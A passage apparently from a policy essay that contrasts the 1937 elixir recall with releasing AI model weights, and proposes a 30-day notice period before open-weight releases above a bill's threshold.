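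The last difference is the most serious. In 1937, after the poisonous elixir began killing people, federal inspectors traced the shipments and recovered more than 230 of the 240 gallons. They could do this because each bottle was a physical object that could be found and seized. When a developer publishes a model's files, anyone can copy them, and no order can bring back the copies. An emergency power therefore works well on a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but hardly at all on one whose files are public.

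This suggests using both plans, for different releases. A company that keeps its model on its own computers could release it without waiting, since officials could halt it the same day. A company that wanted to publish the files of a model above the bill's threshold would give the government 30 days' notice, and a court could review any objection before publication. The extra month would put open developers at a disadvantage to their closed rivals, even though open developers are the most likely to challenge the largest companies. American law also could not impose the wait on a Chinese developer. Gottheimer has proposed keeping Chinese open models off government devices, but everyone else could still download them.
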